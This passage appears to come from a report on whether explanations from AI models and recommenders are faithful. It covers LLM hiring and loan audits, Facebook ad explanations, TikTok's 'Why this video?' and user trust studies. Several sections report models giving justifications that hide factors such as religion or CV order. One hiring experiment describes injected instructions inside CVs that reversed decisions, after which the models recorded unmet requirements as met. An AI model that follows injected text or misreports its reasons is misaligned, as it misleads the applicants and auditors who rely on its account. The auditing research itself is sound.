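| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
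| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models. All the scores are above zero, so the explanations contained some information about what influenced the answers, but they could still be badly wrong about a particular case. On one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations.

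A single score can also hide the kind of error that matters most. GPT-3.5 scored highest on the social-bias questions, but its explanations concealed social bias more often than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's explanations more often concealed the effect of safety training.

### Measurements from 2026

Matton and colleagues checked every factor they found in a small set of questions. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for hidden factors in thousands of decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. A language model read 30 applications for each task and suggested attributes that might matter, such as religion or a formal writing style. For each attribute, a language model wrote two versions of every application, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite. The model being tested then made a decision on both versions.

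Some decisions will differ by chance, so the researchers compared the number of changes in each direction. They counted an attribute as a hidden factor if significantly more decisions changed one way than the other and the model cited the attribute as a justification in at most 30 per cent of the responses where the decision changed.

In one experiment, researchers added a sentence about religion to loan applications without changing the financial details. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 90 extra approvals in 2,500 applications. Only 12.4 per cent of the relevant responses cited religion. In one pair of applications, the model treated a debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the one it rejected and as acceptable in the one it approved, although the ratio was the same.

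They found hidden preferences of this kind in many of the seven models they tested:

| Decision | Models with a hidden preference for women | Models with a hidden preference for applicants associated with ethnic minorities |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Loans | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| University admissions | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

In hiring, the effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points. An effect this small would be invisible in any one explanation, since most applicants would have got the same decision anyway, but it would matter to a regulator looking at thousands of decisions.

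Grok 4.1 Fast's responses included demographic details much more often than those of the other models. One race-related attribute appeared in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. Some responses described the detail as irrelevant to the decision. The researchers' method counts these responses as mentioning the factor, so a model could pass the test even if its responses named a factor and wrongly denied its influence.

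To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain attributes. The method detected 85 per cent of these planted biases and never flagged an openly stated bias as hidden. It can only find attributes that have been proposed for testing. Rewriting an application may also change more than the intended attribute, and a quality check removed 42 per cent of the proposed attributes for this reason. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

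A more favourable result comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who asked whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, a description of a person or situation and asked for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. One task was to say whether a patient had heart disease. A second model then predicted the first model's answer for a similar case that differed in one or two features, once with the explanation and once without it. Their measure is

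gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent of the possible improvement.

Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, depending on the model. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were more capable. This is good evidence that the explanations contain some information about the particular model and are not just sensible-sounding arguments for the answer.

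But in 5 to 15 per cent of cases, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

The two studies are compatible. An explanation such as "I mainly considered the applicant's debts" could predict most loan decisions correctly and still leave out a preference worth 3.7 percentage points. Explanations score well on Mayne and colleagues' measure when they describe a model's general behaviour, while Arcuschin and colleagues looked for specific omissions. A developer who wants to understand a model may find the explanations useful on average, but someone who has to prove that religion played no part in a decision cannot rely on them.

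Models can also write counterfactual explanations, the form that the EU's Court of Justice suggested for CK's credit assessment. The model edits the input in a way that should change its own decision, and the tester runs the model on the edited input to check whether the decision changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models succeed more often. Guiding the model with a rationale made its explanations more plausible, with smaller edits that agreed better with human judgement, but less faithful, since the edits were less likely to change the decision.

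All these tests involve asking the model for an explanation, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that the request itself may influence the decision. If an employer normally asks only for a score, explanations collected later with a different prompt may not describe how the model produced the original scores.

### Reasons in automated hiring

In hiring, an auditor can compare the reason for a recommendation with a document, which most other recommendations lack. If a model writes that a candidate has experience with databases, anyone can look for it in the CV.

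Roy, Majumdar and Deb used this approach in *Can AI Judge You?*, a November 2026 audit of four models with public weights: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They created 210 CVs for 14 jobs, starting with one suitable candidate per job and then removing required qualifications or adding desirable ones.

The models did not always detect the changes. When the researchers removed required qualifications from CVs and asked the models to check for each one, MiniMax detected 26 per cent of the removals and DeepSeek detected 87 per cent. An assessment could therefore credit a candidate with a skill that was no longer in the CV.

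A reason such as "missing qualifications" could also explain a candidate's score without explaining the decision. For a software job, removing three required qualifications lowered the average score MiniMax gave the candidate from 72.0 to 59.5. When the researchers asked for a simple decision, MiniMax still shortlisted the candidate every time.

All four models chose the stronger of two candidates more often when that candidate's CV came second. When it came first, Nemotron and DeepSeek chose the stronger candidate less than half the time. The study did not check whether the models' reasons mentioned order, but a reason based only on qualifications would omit the effect of order.

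In a second experiment, Roy and colleagues used 56 of the CVs to test whether improper instructions could change a model's decision. Some instructions came from users without the authority to make exceptions, and others were inside the CVs. The researchers compared the model's reasons before and after the instruction in 2,191 cases where it asked for the opposite of the original decision.

| Result of the improper instruction | Cases | New problems in the justification |
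|---|---|---|
| The decision reversed | 93 | 93 (100%) |
| The decision stayed the same | 2,098 | 8 (0.4%) |

In one reversed case, the model had first rejected a candidate for not meeting the requirements. After the instruction, it shortlisted the same candidate and recorded the requirements as met. A recruiter who saw only the second record would have seen a reason that matched the decision.

The 100 per cent figure is less surprising than it looks, because the candidate's qualifications and the hiring rules had not changed, and no accurate assessment of them could support the opposite decision. In practice, a reason that agrees with its decision is weak evidence that the decision was proper. The eight problems in unchanged decisions also matter, because an auditor who looked only for changed decisions would have missed them.

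Roy and colleagues measured whether the reasons were consistent with the CV, the rules and the user's permissions. They state that such consistency does not establish whether the reasons reflect the models' internal computation. As the nurse example shows, a reason could be consistent with the CV and still omit what determined the outcome.

Ideally, researchers would know the true causes before testing an explanation. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) came close to this by writing a causal model of job applicants and generating applications from it. In the causal model, gender affects a candidate's quality only through other attributes, such as education and work experience. Changing the gender therefore also updates those attributes, and GPT-4o writes a new personal statement to match. The difference between the screening model's predictions for the two statements is the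 effect of gender that an explanation should report.

Changing only the name on a CV measures the direct effect of gender, while LIBERTy also includes gender's effect through education and experience. An explanation could be right about one effect and wrong about the other.

LIBERTy tests separate explanation methods, not reasons that a model gives for its own decisions. The best method estimated an attribute's effect by finding similar applications that differed in that attribute. In 72 per cent of comparisons on the job applications, it correctly judged which of two changes mattered more. A method that had a language model rewrite the application was correct in 52 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. The three attributes that most influenced GPT-4o's screening decisions were work experience, education and race. Both methods identified work experience and education but missed race.

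### Stated criteria and actual weights

Another way to check a model's reasons is to infer what it gives weight to from many of its decisions. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, did this at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. They created 10,800 profiles from every combination of attributes such as skills, experience, daily rate and first name. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated each profile for each of 16 projects, a total of 172,800 combinations.

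Because every attribute varied independently, Hoffmann and colleagues could estimate each one's average effect on the score. A simple weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. Too little experience and a lack of previous work on the platform lowered scores most. Gender and ethnicity had little effect on average, but they changed how much some other attributes counted. The model also wrote a short explanation for each score, but the researchers calculated the weights from the scores alone. Comparing the explanations with the weights would show whether the explanations cited the attributes that counted most.

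Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made a comparison of this kind with weights they had set themselves. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 imaginary people, without giving the models the weights behind those choices. Each person was shopping for a different thing and had five random preferences. One, "Macbeth", was buying a flat and might, for example, have a strong liking for low ceilings.

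The researchers estimated how heavily the trained models weighted each attribute in new choices, and separately asked the models to report those weights. The correlation between used and reported weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models were not just guessing what people usually want. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for imaginary people whose weights were not in the examples.

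This is some of the best evidence that a model can report what drives its choices. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights. A recommender's developer could run the same test and publish the correlation. Users would learn more from that than from a general promise of transparency.

Motger, Franch and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mobile App Recommendation Dynamics in General-Purpose LLMs*, asked ten general-purpose models to recommend mobile apps and explain how they had ranked them. The researchers sorted the answers into 16 criteria, which only partly matched the measures developers use to improve an app's position in app stores, such as ratings and downloads.

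The researchers then told the models which criteria to use, expecting their recommendations to become more alike. The recommendations changed, but the models agreed with each other less than before. Models can therefore apply the same stated criteria and produce different lists. This result is weaker evidence that the models misreport their criteria, because two models could both rank apps by security and disagree about which app is most secure.

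### Whether a reason written first causes the choice

A recommender like SK Telecom's still has the customer's full history after it has written its reason. The history can affect which product it recommends in two ways, through the reason or directly. Suppose a customer has bought running shoes and sports drinks. The model writes "This customer needs to carry water on long runs" and then recommends a bottle. It might have recommended the bottle whatever it had written, because people who buy sports drinks often buy bottles.

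Park and colleagues' experiments show that writing reasons helps a model recommend the right product. Their model put the right grocery product first in 6.83 per cent of tests, compared with 6.57 per cent for the best alternative. For office products, the figures were 5.14 and 3.15 per cent. The same model did worse when it named a product without writing a reason, and so did a model that wrote reasons but had not been trained on them.

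These comparisons do not show that the content of the reason matters. Writing any relevant text first might help a model, and a model that has learned to write a reason may do worse simply because the format has changed. In an eight-week trial with real customers, people clicked on the new system's recommendations 1.48 times as often as on those chosen by staff, and 1.61 times as often as on those from a conventional model. Only the new system showed reasons, so the extra clicks could have come from better products or from more persuasive text.

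The training data are another reason for doubt, because GPT-4o was given what each customer had bought when it wrote the reasons. If someone bought printer paper for a child's school project, it might have written that they were setting up a home office. The smaller model was trained to imitate such guesses, so its reasons could sound sensible and even improve its predictions without being true of the customer.

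A better test would change the reason and keep the customer's history the same. If the tester replaces the sentence about long runs with "This customer cooks a lot of Italian food" and the model now recommends pasta, the reason has influenced the choice. If the model still recommends the bottle, the original sentence probably made little difference. Repeating this for many customers would show how often changing the reason changes the recommendation.

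Researchers have found that a model's written reasoning can influence its choices. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models can act on bad reasoning and then give an explanation that makes the result look acceptable. Anyone testing a recommender's explanations must therefore test the text the customer sees. If a service keeps the model's working private and displays a separate summary, evidence that the working affected the choice does not show that the summary is faithful.

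The reverse test keeps the reason the same and changes the history. If the recommended product still changes, the history contains a cause that the reason leaves out. This happened with RecPIE, whose predicted ratings changed even though its explanations stayed the same.

A developer could make the written reason the only personal information behind a recommendation by giving that reason to a second model, which would choose without seeing the customer's history. The recommendations might be less accurate, and the first model could still write different reasons for men and women with the same history. A developer could detect this difference only by changing the customer's gender and running both models again.

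## Tests of Facebook's and TikTok's explanations in use

Outsiders can control some of the facts that a platform's explanations describe, even though they cannot delete an input from its model and rerun the model. An advertiser knows which people it asked Facebook to reach. Someone who runs a TikTok account knows what they have watched, liked and posted with it. Either can compare the platform's stated reason with their own records.

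Suppose a researcher places an ad for people interested in both photography and chess. The explanation shown to a recipient is incomplete if it lists only photography, and false if it lists gardening, which the researcher did not target.

### Facebook ads with known targeting

Andreou and colleagues used this method to test Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button. They built a browser extension that recorded the ads people saw and the explanation for each one. Thirty-five of the researchers' colleagues and relatives installed it, and it collected 26,173 different ads. Almost all of these came from advertisers other than the researchers. The researchers did not know how those advertisers had targeted their ads, so they could study the wording of Facebook's explanations for them but not their accuracy.

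To check the explanations' accuracy, the researchers bought ads. Reaching so few people was hard, so they usually bid €25 per thousand views when Facebook suggested €7 or €8. They also targeted the city where most of the volunteers lived, or uploaded contact lists that mixed the volunteers with hundreds or thousands of strangers. The ads promoted a holiday in Saarbrücken or Nice, each in slightly different words so that the researchers could match it to its campaign. Of 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer, producing 254 explanations seen by 14 people.

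Most explanations on Facebook had two parts. The first was one attribute of the people the advertiser wanted to reach, such as an interest. The second was a warning that there might be other reasons, along with an age range, a gender and a location.

The first part never named more than one attribute. The researchers ran 51 campaigns that required recipients to have two attributes and 28 that required three. Every recipient had all of them, but each explanation mentioned just one. Facebook appeared to choose it by a fixed rule:

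| What the advertiser specified | Campaigns | What the explanation mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Two attributes of the same type, such as interests in video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) | 23 | The more common one |
| An interest and a demographic attribute | 3 | The demographic attribute |
| An interest and a behaviour | 3 | The interest |
| A behaviour and a contact list | 1 | The contact list |
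| A contact list, excluding people with a certain attribute | 3 | The contact list |

The more common attribute is usually less informative. For example, a lender might advertise to people interested in both video games and debt advice on a site with 1,000 users, of whom 900 have the first interest and 50 have the second. The explanation "The advertiser wants to reach people interested in video games" would be true, but that interest rules out only 100 people, while the interest in debt advice rules out 950.

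Andreou and colleagues warn that an advertiser could exploit this rule to hide a sensitive attribute by adding one that nearly everyone has, such as using Facebook on a mobile device, which applied to 2 billion people. The type of attribute seemed to take priority over how common it was, so the added attribute would have to be of the same type as the sensitive one or of a type that Facebook preferred to mention. Adding a demographic attribute would probably hide any interest.

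The explanations never showed which groups an advertiser had excluded. If an employer had advertised a job to everyone on a list except people interested in parenting, the explanation would presumably have shown only the list. The excluded people would never see the ad or its explanation.

Some of Facebook's explanations named a location the advertiser had not chosen. In 65 campaigns the researchers specified no location, yet the second part of every explanation suggested that the advertiser might want to reach people living in or near a particular place. The place matched the recipient's location, so different people saw Paris, Nice or Germany. The researchers suspect that Facebook added the location automatically, and they do not think it meant to mislead anyone. By their definitions, these explanations are not incorrect, but they are misleading because they give the reader a false idea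 of what the advertiser asked for.

Facebook's explanations were vaguest when ads were targeted using the most sensitive data. At the time, 45 per cent of Facebook's ready-made targeting attributes in the United States came from data brokers, companies that collect information such as people's income and purchases. In three campaigns the researchers used an attribute from the broker Acxiom, and the explanations mentioned Acxiom but not the attribute. A user targeted for their income would have learned only that Acxiom had supplied some data.

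On its ad preferences page, Facebook also explained how it had inferred each user's interests. The researchers collected 9,929 of these explanations, and 97 per cent did not identify the action that led to the inference. A typical one attributed an interest to liking "a page related to" it, without naming the page. To check whether such reasons were true, the researchers created an account and liked 22 pages about American politics and television. Facebook inferred 27 interests and correctly attributed all of them to liking pages. Even so, a user who wanted to remove the cause of an unwelcome interest would not have known which page to unlike.

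A sample of 35 acquaintances cannot show how common each fault was across Facebook. It does show that explanations are not always complete, because the researchers found an incomplete one in every campaign that used several attributes. The rule for choosing which attribute to mention is less certain, since some combinations were tested in only one or three campaigns.

The comparison also covered only how the advertiser selected an audience, not the auction. The unusually high bids were probably one of the main reasons the volunteers saw these ads, yet none of the ten types of explanation the researchers recorded mentions a bid. The advertiser's records were also an imperfect guide to whom Facebook had chosen, because Facebook's terms allowed it to broaden an advertiser's criteria when it expected better results.

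### Facebook ads after the move to automated targeting

Meta has since taken over more of the decision about who sees an ad. It removed thousands of targeting categories between 2022 and 2024, partly in response to legal settlements over discrimination. It also introduced Advantage+ audience, which uses people's past purchases and browsing, along with the behaviour of similar users, to find likely customers without requiring the advertiser to describe them. If an advertiser asks only for adults in the United States and Meta's model chooses among them, users can learn almost nothing about why they saw the ad from an accurate explanation of the advertiser's choices.

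Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, examined what users could learn and change under this arrangement. They recruited 201 Facebook users in early 2024 and assigned each a topic, either parenting or body weight control. In three rounds about a week apart, participants shared ads from their feeds, along with Facebook's explanations. They shared eight ads in the first round and seven in each of the other two, for a total of 3,868.

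In the second round, the researchers asked a randomly chosen group to select "See less" for their topic in Facebook's ad settings. Forty-six people did so for parenting and 28 for body weight control. Facebook promised on its help page that they would get fewer ads about the topic and that advertisers could no longer target them based on their interest in it.

The researchers gave each ad a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how closely it related to the topic. The table shows the average as a percentage of the ads people saw.

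| Topic and group | Before | Just after | A week later | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting, "See less" | 16.3% | 10.8% | 13.9% | −2.4 points |
| Parenting, no action | 13.0% | 12.3% | 19.1% | +6.1 points |
| Body weight, "See less" | 3.8% | 6.0% | 11.4% | +7.6 points |
| Body weight, no action | 2.9% | 12.0% | 16.1% | +13.2 points |

Related ads became more common in three of the four groups, probably because of the study itself. Most participants had seen no ads on their topic at first, so the researchers asked them to visit the websites of companies such as Pampers and WeightWatchers, which report visits to Meta. These visits made the test harder for Facebook's control to pass, because advertisers don't need an interest category to target people who have visited their sites. But Facebook had also promised fewer ads about the topic, regardless of how advertisers targeted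 them.

Among people who chose "See less", the overall change was 8.5 points lower for parenting and 5.6 points lower for body weight control than among those who took no action. With seven ads per round, each difference is about half an ad per person. Neither was statistically significant (p = 0.23 and p = 0.13).

Castleman and Korolova conclude that the control is ineffective, but their data show only that any effect was too small for this study to detect. One more or one fewer ad changed a person's share by 14 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Either way, the control fell short for users who expected it to remove the topic entirely.

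The control may also have worked less well for the people most likely to need it. Among those who chose "See less" for parenting, the share of related ads rose from 15.5 to 18.3 per cent for women aged 25 to 45 and fell from 18.7 to 4.1 per cent for everyone else. After correction for multiple tests, this difference was significant only at the researchers' lenient 10 per cent threshold. They found no such difference for the topic of body weight control.

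To study the explanations, the researchers looked for ads that made sense only in one area, such as those for houses, local events or businesses with a local phone number. Of the explanations for these ads, 67 per cent gave only generic criteria, such as being over 18 and living in the United States, 17 per cent mentioned an interest, and 16 per cent mentioned an activity, such as visiting the advertiser's website.

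There are two ways to read the 67 per cent. For example, a user near a dentist in Ohio might see the dentist's ad with the explanation that the dentist wants to reach adults in the United States. The dentist may have asked for that audience and left Meta's model to find people close to the surgery, in which case the explanation is true of the dentist's choice but leaves out why the ad reached this user. Or the dentist may have asked for people in Ohio, and Facebook may have reported the choice too broadly.

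Castleman and Korolova favour the first reading and suspect Advantage+ is responsible. They could not test this directly because Facebook does not disclose which ads use Advantage+, and they describe their evidence as circumstantial. Unlike Andreou and colleagues, they had not placed the ads, so they had to infer the likely targeting from the content. Researchers could settle the matter by combining the two methods. They would buy pairs of identical local ads, choose the area themselves for one ad in each pair, let Advantage+ choose it for the other, and compare the explanations.

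The explanations were also little help with unwanted ads. In the final round, participants saw 222 ads related to their topics, and most explanations were again generic. A woman who had asked for fewer parenting ads might learn that a nappy company wanted to reach adults in the United States. She would not learn from this why she was still seeing the ads, and she cannot change her age or country in Facebook's ad settings.

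In 2023 Meta added to its explanations a list of some of the user's own activity, generated by machine-learning models similar to those that deliver the ads. Castleman and Korolova classified explanations by their targeting information, so their percentages do not measure the accuracy of the activity list. Checking it would require accounts with a known history, like those researchers used to test TikTok.

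### TikTok's "Why this video?"

TikTok began explaining its recommendations in December 2022. According to Tubefilter (2022), users could open the sharing panel on a video and tap "Why this video?". The reasons included a user's likes, shares, follows and comments, and whether a video was popular in their region. A reporter for dot.LA found that many short videos had no explanation, and that a "learn more" link led to a June 2020 article with much the same information.

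In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) tested the reasons TikTok gives for recommending videos. They used sockpuppet accounts, which are automated accounts whose behaviour researchers control and record. Some liked or shared videos or followed other accounts, while others did not engage with anything. The researchers compared the reasons with each account's activity and with information about the videos.

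Many explanations did not match what the accounts had done. One account had never posted a comment, but TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 per cent of the videos it recommended to that account.

The error also makes the same reason less reliable as evidence when TikTok gives it to people who do comment. If an account that comments often received it on 50 per cent of its videos, the reason would be only about one and a half times as common for that account as for one that had never commented. It would be poor evidence that a person comments at all, and even poorer evidence that their comments led to the recommendation.

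There are several innocent ways in which the false reason could have arisen:

- TikTok may use loose templates. When it launched the feature, it grouped watching, liking, sharing, commenting and searching together as "user interactions", in a list quoted by Social Media Today. The software may detect that an account has interacted with similar videos in some way, then display a sentence that fits only one kind of interaction.
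- The recommender may have used other people's behaviour. If viewers with a similar history had commented on similar videos, a badly worded template could turn "people like you" into "you".
- TikTok may have recorded another action, such as opening the comments, as posting one.

If the explanation came from a loose template, it could be roughly right, because the account's viewing might have contributed to the recommendation. But the sentence would still be false and could mislead people. Someone who wanted fewer videos of a certain kind might stop commenting on them but keep watching them to the end, even though watching was what had mattered.

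Comparing accounts could help identify the source of the error. If the commenting reason appeared only on accounts that liked or shared videos, TikTok would probably be using one template for all deliberate interactions. If it appeared just as often on accounts that only scrolled, TikTok might be filling in the reason with little regard for the account's history.

Mousavi and colleagues also found that some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", were always present. Such a reason may be true of every video in the feed, so it cannot explain why TikTok chose one popular video over another.

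An explanation can match an account's behaviour and still name only a minor cause of the recommendation. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), which combined automated accounts with data from real users, found that following accounts and liking videos had the most influence on how personalised a feed became. If a person had followed a cook and once searched for a recipe, TikTok could truthfully tell them "You searched for similar videos", even if following the cook had mattered far more.

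### Repeating a test on TikTok

Findings about TikTok's recommendations can go out of date quickly. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce earlier studies of what personalises a feed. They used a similarity measure from Mousavi and colleagues but did not retest TikTok's explanations, so their work neither confirms nor contradicts the 34 per cent figure. The problems they met would also affect anyone trying to reproduce that figure.

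The reproduction took about nine person-months of work over five months. The published code for one earlier study lacked a description of its database, and the link to another study's code did not work. One original experiment had focused on a sports event that was long over. TikTok's web page had also changed, and changed several more times during the work. *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok*, a summary by the same Slovak research institute, KInIT, gives the example of a program that looks for a button labelled "Allow All" and stops working when TikTok renames the button "Accept".

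TikTok also banned five of the automated accounts towards the end of the study and 15 more afterwards. In Italy it banned them so quickly that the researchers had to give up. They suspect that unreliable proxy servers, which were not always in the advertised country, made the accounts look suspicious.

Mosnar and colleagues ran their accounts in January and February 2025 and got different results from the earlier studies. Watching videos now had more influence than following people, especially when an account watched a video several times. Liking videos on a topic at first reduced the share of videos on that topic, which began to rise only after about 1,000 videos. If TikTok's recommender changed between the studies, a template that gave the right reason in 2022 could have become inaccurate by 2025.

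But part of the change may come from the methods. Accounts in different countries saw almost entirely different videos by one measure of similarity, but about 65 per cent of their videos were similar by a looser measure that required only one matching hashtag. For accounts in the same country, the looser measure gave 80 to 90 per cent. A test of the reason "You liked similar videos" faces the same difficulty, because TikTok and the researchers may disagree about which videos are similar. The claim about commenting avoids this problem, because an account that has never commented has not commented on similar videos under any definition.

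The researchers also requested TikTok's records of the accounts under the GDPR. The lists of watched videos were almost exactly right, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that people used only through the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected.

This could mislead someone testing explanations. Suppose an automated account likes 100 dog videos on the website, and TikTok's explanations never mention those likes. The tester might accuse TikTok of hiding a cause, when the recommender may never have received the likes. The finding about comments is again safer, because a lost record could not explain why TikTok mentioned something the account had never done.

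Chance makes individual recommendations even harder to interpret. Two accounts that behaved identically at the same time had an average hashtag similarity of 10 per cent, down from 35 per cent in an earlier study. If only one of two accounts liked dog videos, and only that account saw a particular dog video, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Controls in late 2026

It is unclear whether TikTok still offers "Why this video?" in late 2026. Both companies have been adding ways to influence a feed, which Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, describes:

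| Service | Control | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Since October 2026, users can describe their interests and give feedback in their own words | Meta combines the instructions with its existing signals |
| Instagram | "Your Algorithm" lets users adjust topics in the main feed, short videos and Explore | – |
| TikTok | "Manage Topics" and keyword filters | Topic settings do not remove a subject entirely |

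On Facebook, a language model interprets what users write, and Meta states that recommendations can change within the same session.

Controls over recommendations can help users test an app's explanations. If an app says it recommended gardening videos because a user seems interested in gardening, the user can ask for fewer and see what happens. A clear drop would suggest that the interest had mattered. No change would be harder to interpret, because the interest might have played no part, or the service might have given the request less weight than the user's earlier viewing.

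Trattner, who studies news recommenders, wants researchers to test these corrections over time. They could check whether "show less" makes a topic appear less often than in a suitable baseline, and whether an excluded topic returns too early. The baseline is essential because feeds change anyway. In Castleman and Korolova's study, people who asked for fewer ads about body weight control got more of them, but the increase was larger among people who had not asked. Facebook's new controls were less than two months old at the start of December 2026, and it is unclear whether anyone outside Meta has published a test of them.

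### What cloned accounts can establish

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested one of TikTok's older controls, the "Not Interested" button, using new accounts that copied another account's viewing history. They recorded the data that the mobile app sent to TikTok while an account watched videos, then sent equivalent data from new accounts that had watched nothing. In a check, four of these clones received about as many cooking videos as the original account, and all received considerably more than accounts with no history.

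Cloning accounts makes a counterfactual test possible on a live platform. The researchers give two accounts the same viewing history, use one of them differently, and compare what TikTok recommends next. This is close to changing one input and rerunning the model, but recommendations also vary randomly, so the researchers have to compare many videos.

They first gave accounts an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Each account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results, then went through 200 recommended videos, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. On the cooking account, 89 of the 200 videos were about cooking, compared with 17 on an account that skipped everything. For sports betting, the numbers were 89 and 3.

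The researchers then cloned a cooking account and varied how the clones behaved. Cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for clones that kept watching cooking videos, 16 per cent for those that skipped them, and 4.75 per cent for those that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from that of accounts without a history. The button therefore had a large effect in this experiment, even though these clones watched each video before rejecting it.

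The results varied more when the researchers ran the full experiment five times for each topic. They also had some accounts start watching the topic again while others continued to reject it. The last two columns show how often the accounts that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic.

| Topic | "Not Interested" worked better than skipping | Topic returned after skipping | Topic returned after "Not Interested" |
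|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* reports that unwanted topics may return within minutes after someone stops pressing the button. But these accounts also began watching the videos again, so TikTok may have been responding to renewed interest rather than dropping the earlier request. An account that stopped pressing the button but continued to skip the videos would distinguish between the two explanations.

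Kaplan and colleagues did not examine TikTok's explanations, but their method would be suitable for testing them. Researchers could make two clones of an account and use only one to like cooking videos. If "You liked similar videos" then appeared equally often on both, the explanation would not depend on liking videos. If it appeared only on the clone that liked videos, and that clone also received more cooking videos, the explanation would have passed a demanding test.

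Even then, the researchers would know only what was true on average. The cooking account saw 89 cooking videos, and the account that skipped everything saw 17. If the cooking account's behaviour only added cooking videos and never replaced any, about 72 of the 89 were there because of that behaviour, and the other 17 would have appeared anyway. "You watched similar videos" would then be the right kind of reason for roughly four in five of them. But the two groups can't be told apart from outside, so nobody could say whether the reason was right for a particular video.

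The comparison would also leave most of the process unexplained. For a video among the 72, viewing history explains why TikTok favoured cooking, but not why it picked this recipe from the thousands available. The choice might have depended on the video's popularity, other users' behaviour, or a rule limiting how often one creator appears. Outsiders cannot vary most of these factors, and they never see the videos TikTok nearly chose instead. TikTok could investigate by rerunning its system for that one recommendation, if it had kept the candidate videos, their scores and the rules in force at the time.

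## Studies of how people judge and use explanations

People who read an explanation of a recommendation can usually check it only against what they know about the item and themselves, because they cannot clone an account or rerun the model. Experiments suggest that this is rarely enough to tell a faithful explanation from one that merely sounds right, and that both kinds can change people's choices.

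Researchers have judged explanations by their appeal since at least 2000, when Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl published *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*. They asked 78 users of the film site MovieLens to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to see a recommended film given each of 21 explanations. A simple bar chart of ratings from people with similar tastes scored highest. A statement that MovieLens had predicted the user's past ratings correctly 80 per cent of the time scored almost as high, although it contained no information about the film. An invented bar chart would presumably have worked as well as a real one, because participants had no way to check it.

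### Explanations with no content

In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she wanted to copy only five pages, 60 per cent agreed if she gave no reason, and 94 per cent agreed if she said she was in a rush. But 93 per cent agreed if she said she had to make copies.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea with a diet app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third group read that the app used her details to work out her calorie needs,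 and saw how certain each recommendation was.

| Explanations (10 people per group) | Trusted the algorithm | Felt they understood how it reached its results | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Empty | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Informative | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Empty explanations produced nearly as much trust as informative ones, and slightly more people felt they understood the app when the explanations were empty. Even the informative explanations were not faithful, because the app was a mock-up with no algorithm.

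The salad result is weaker. With ten people per group, the difference between none and four choosing salad could be due to chance. The "empty" text also claimed that the recommended meal would give the best result, and the four who chose salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

A larger experiment found a limit to the effect. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the age at which imaginary Americans should start drawing their state pension to receive the most money. Participants practised on ten cases with no explanations, empty explanations, or explanations that reflected how an online pension calculator reached the best answer. They then did ten more cases without help.

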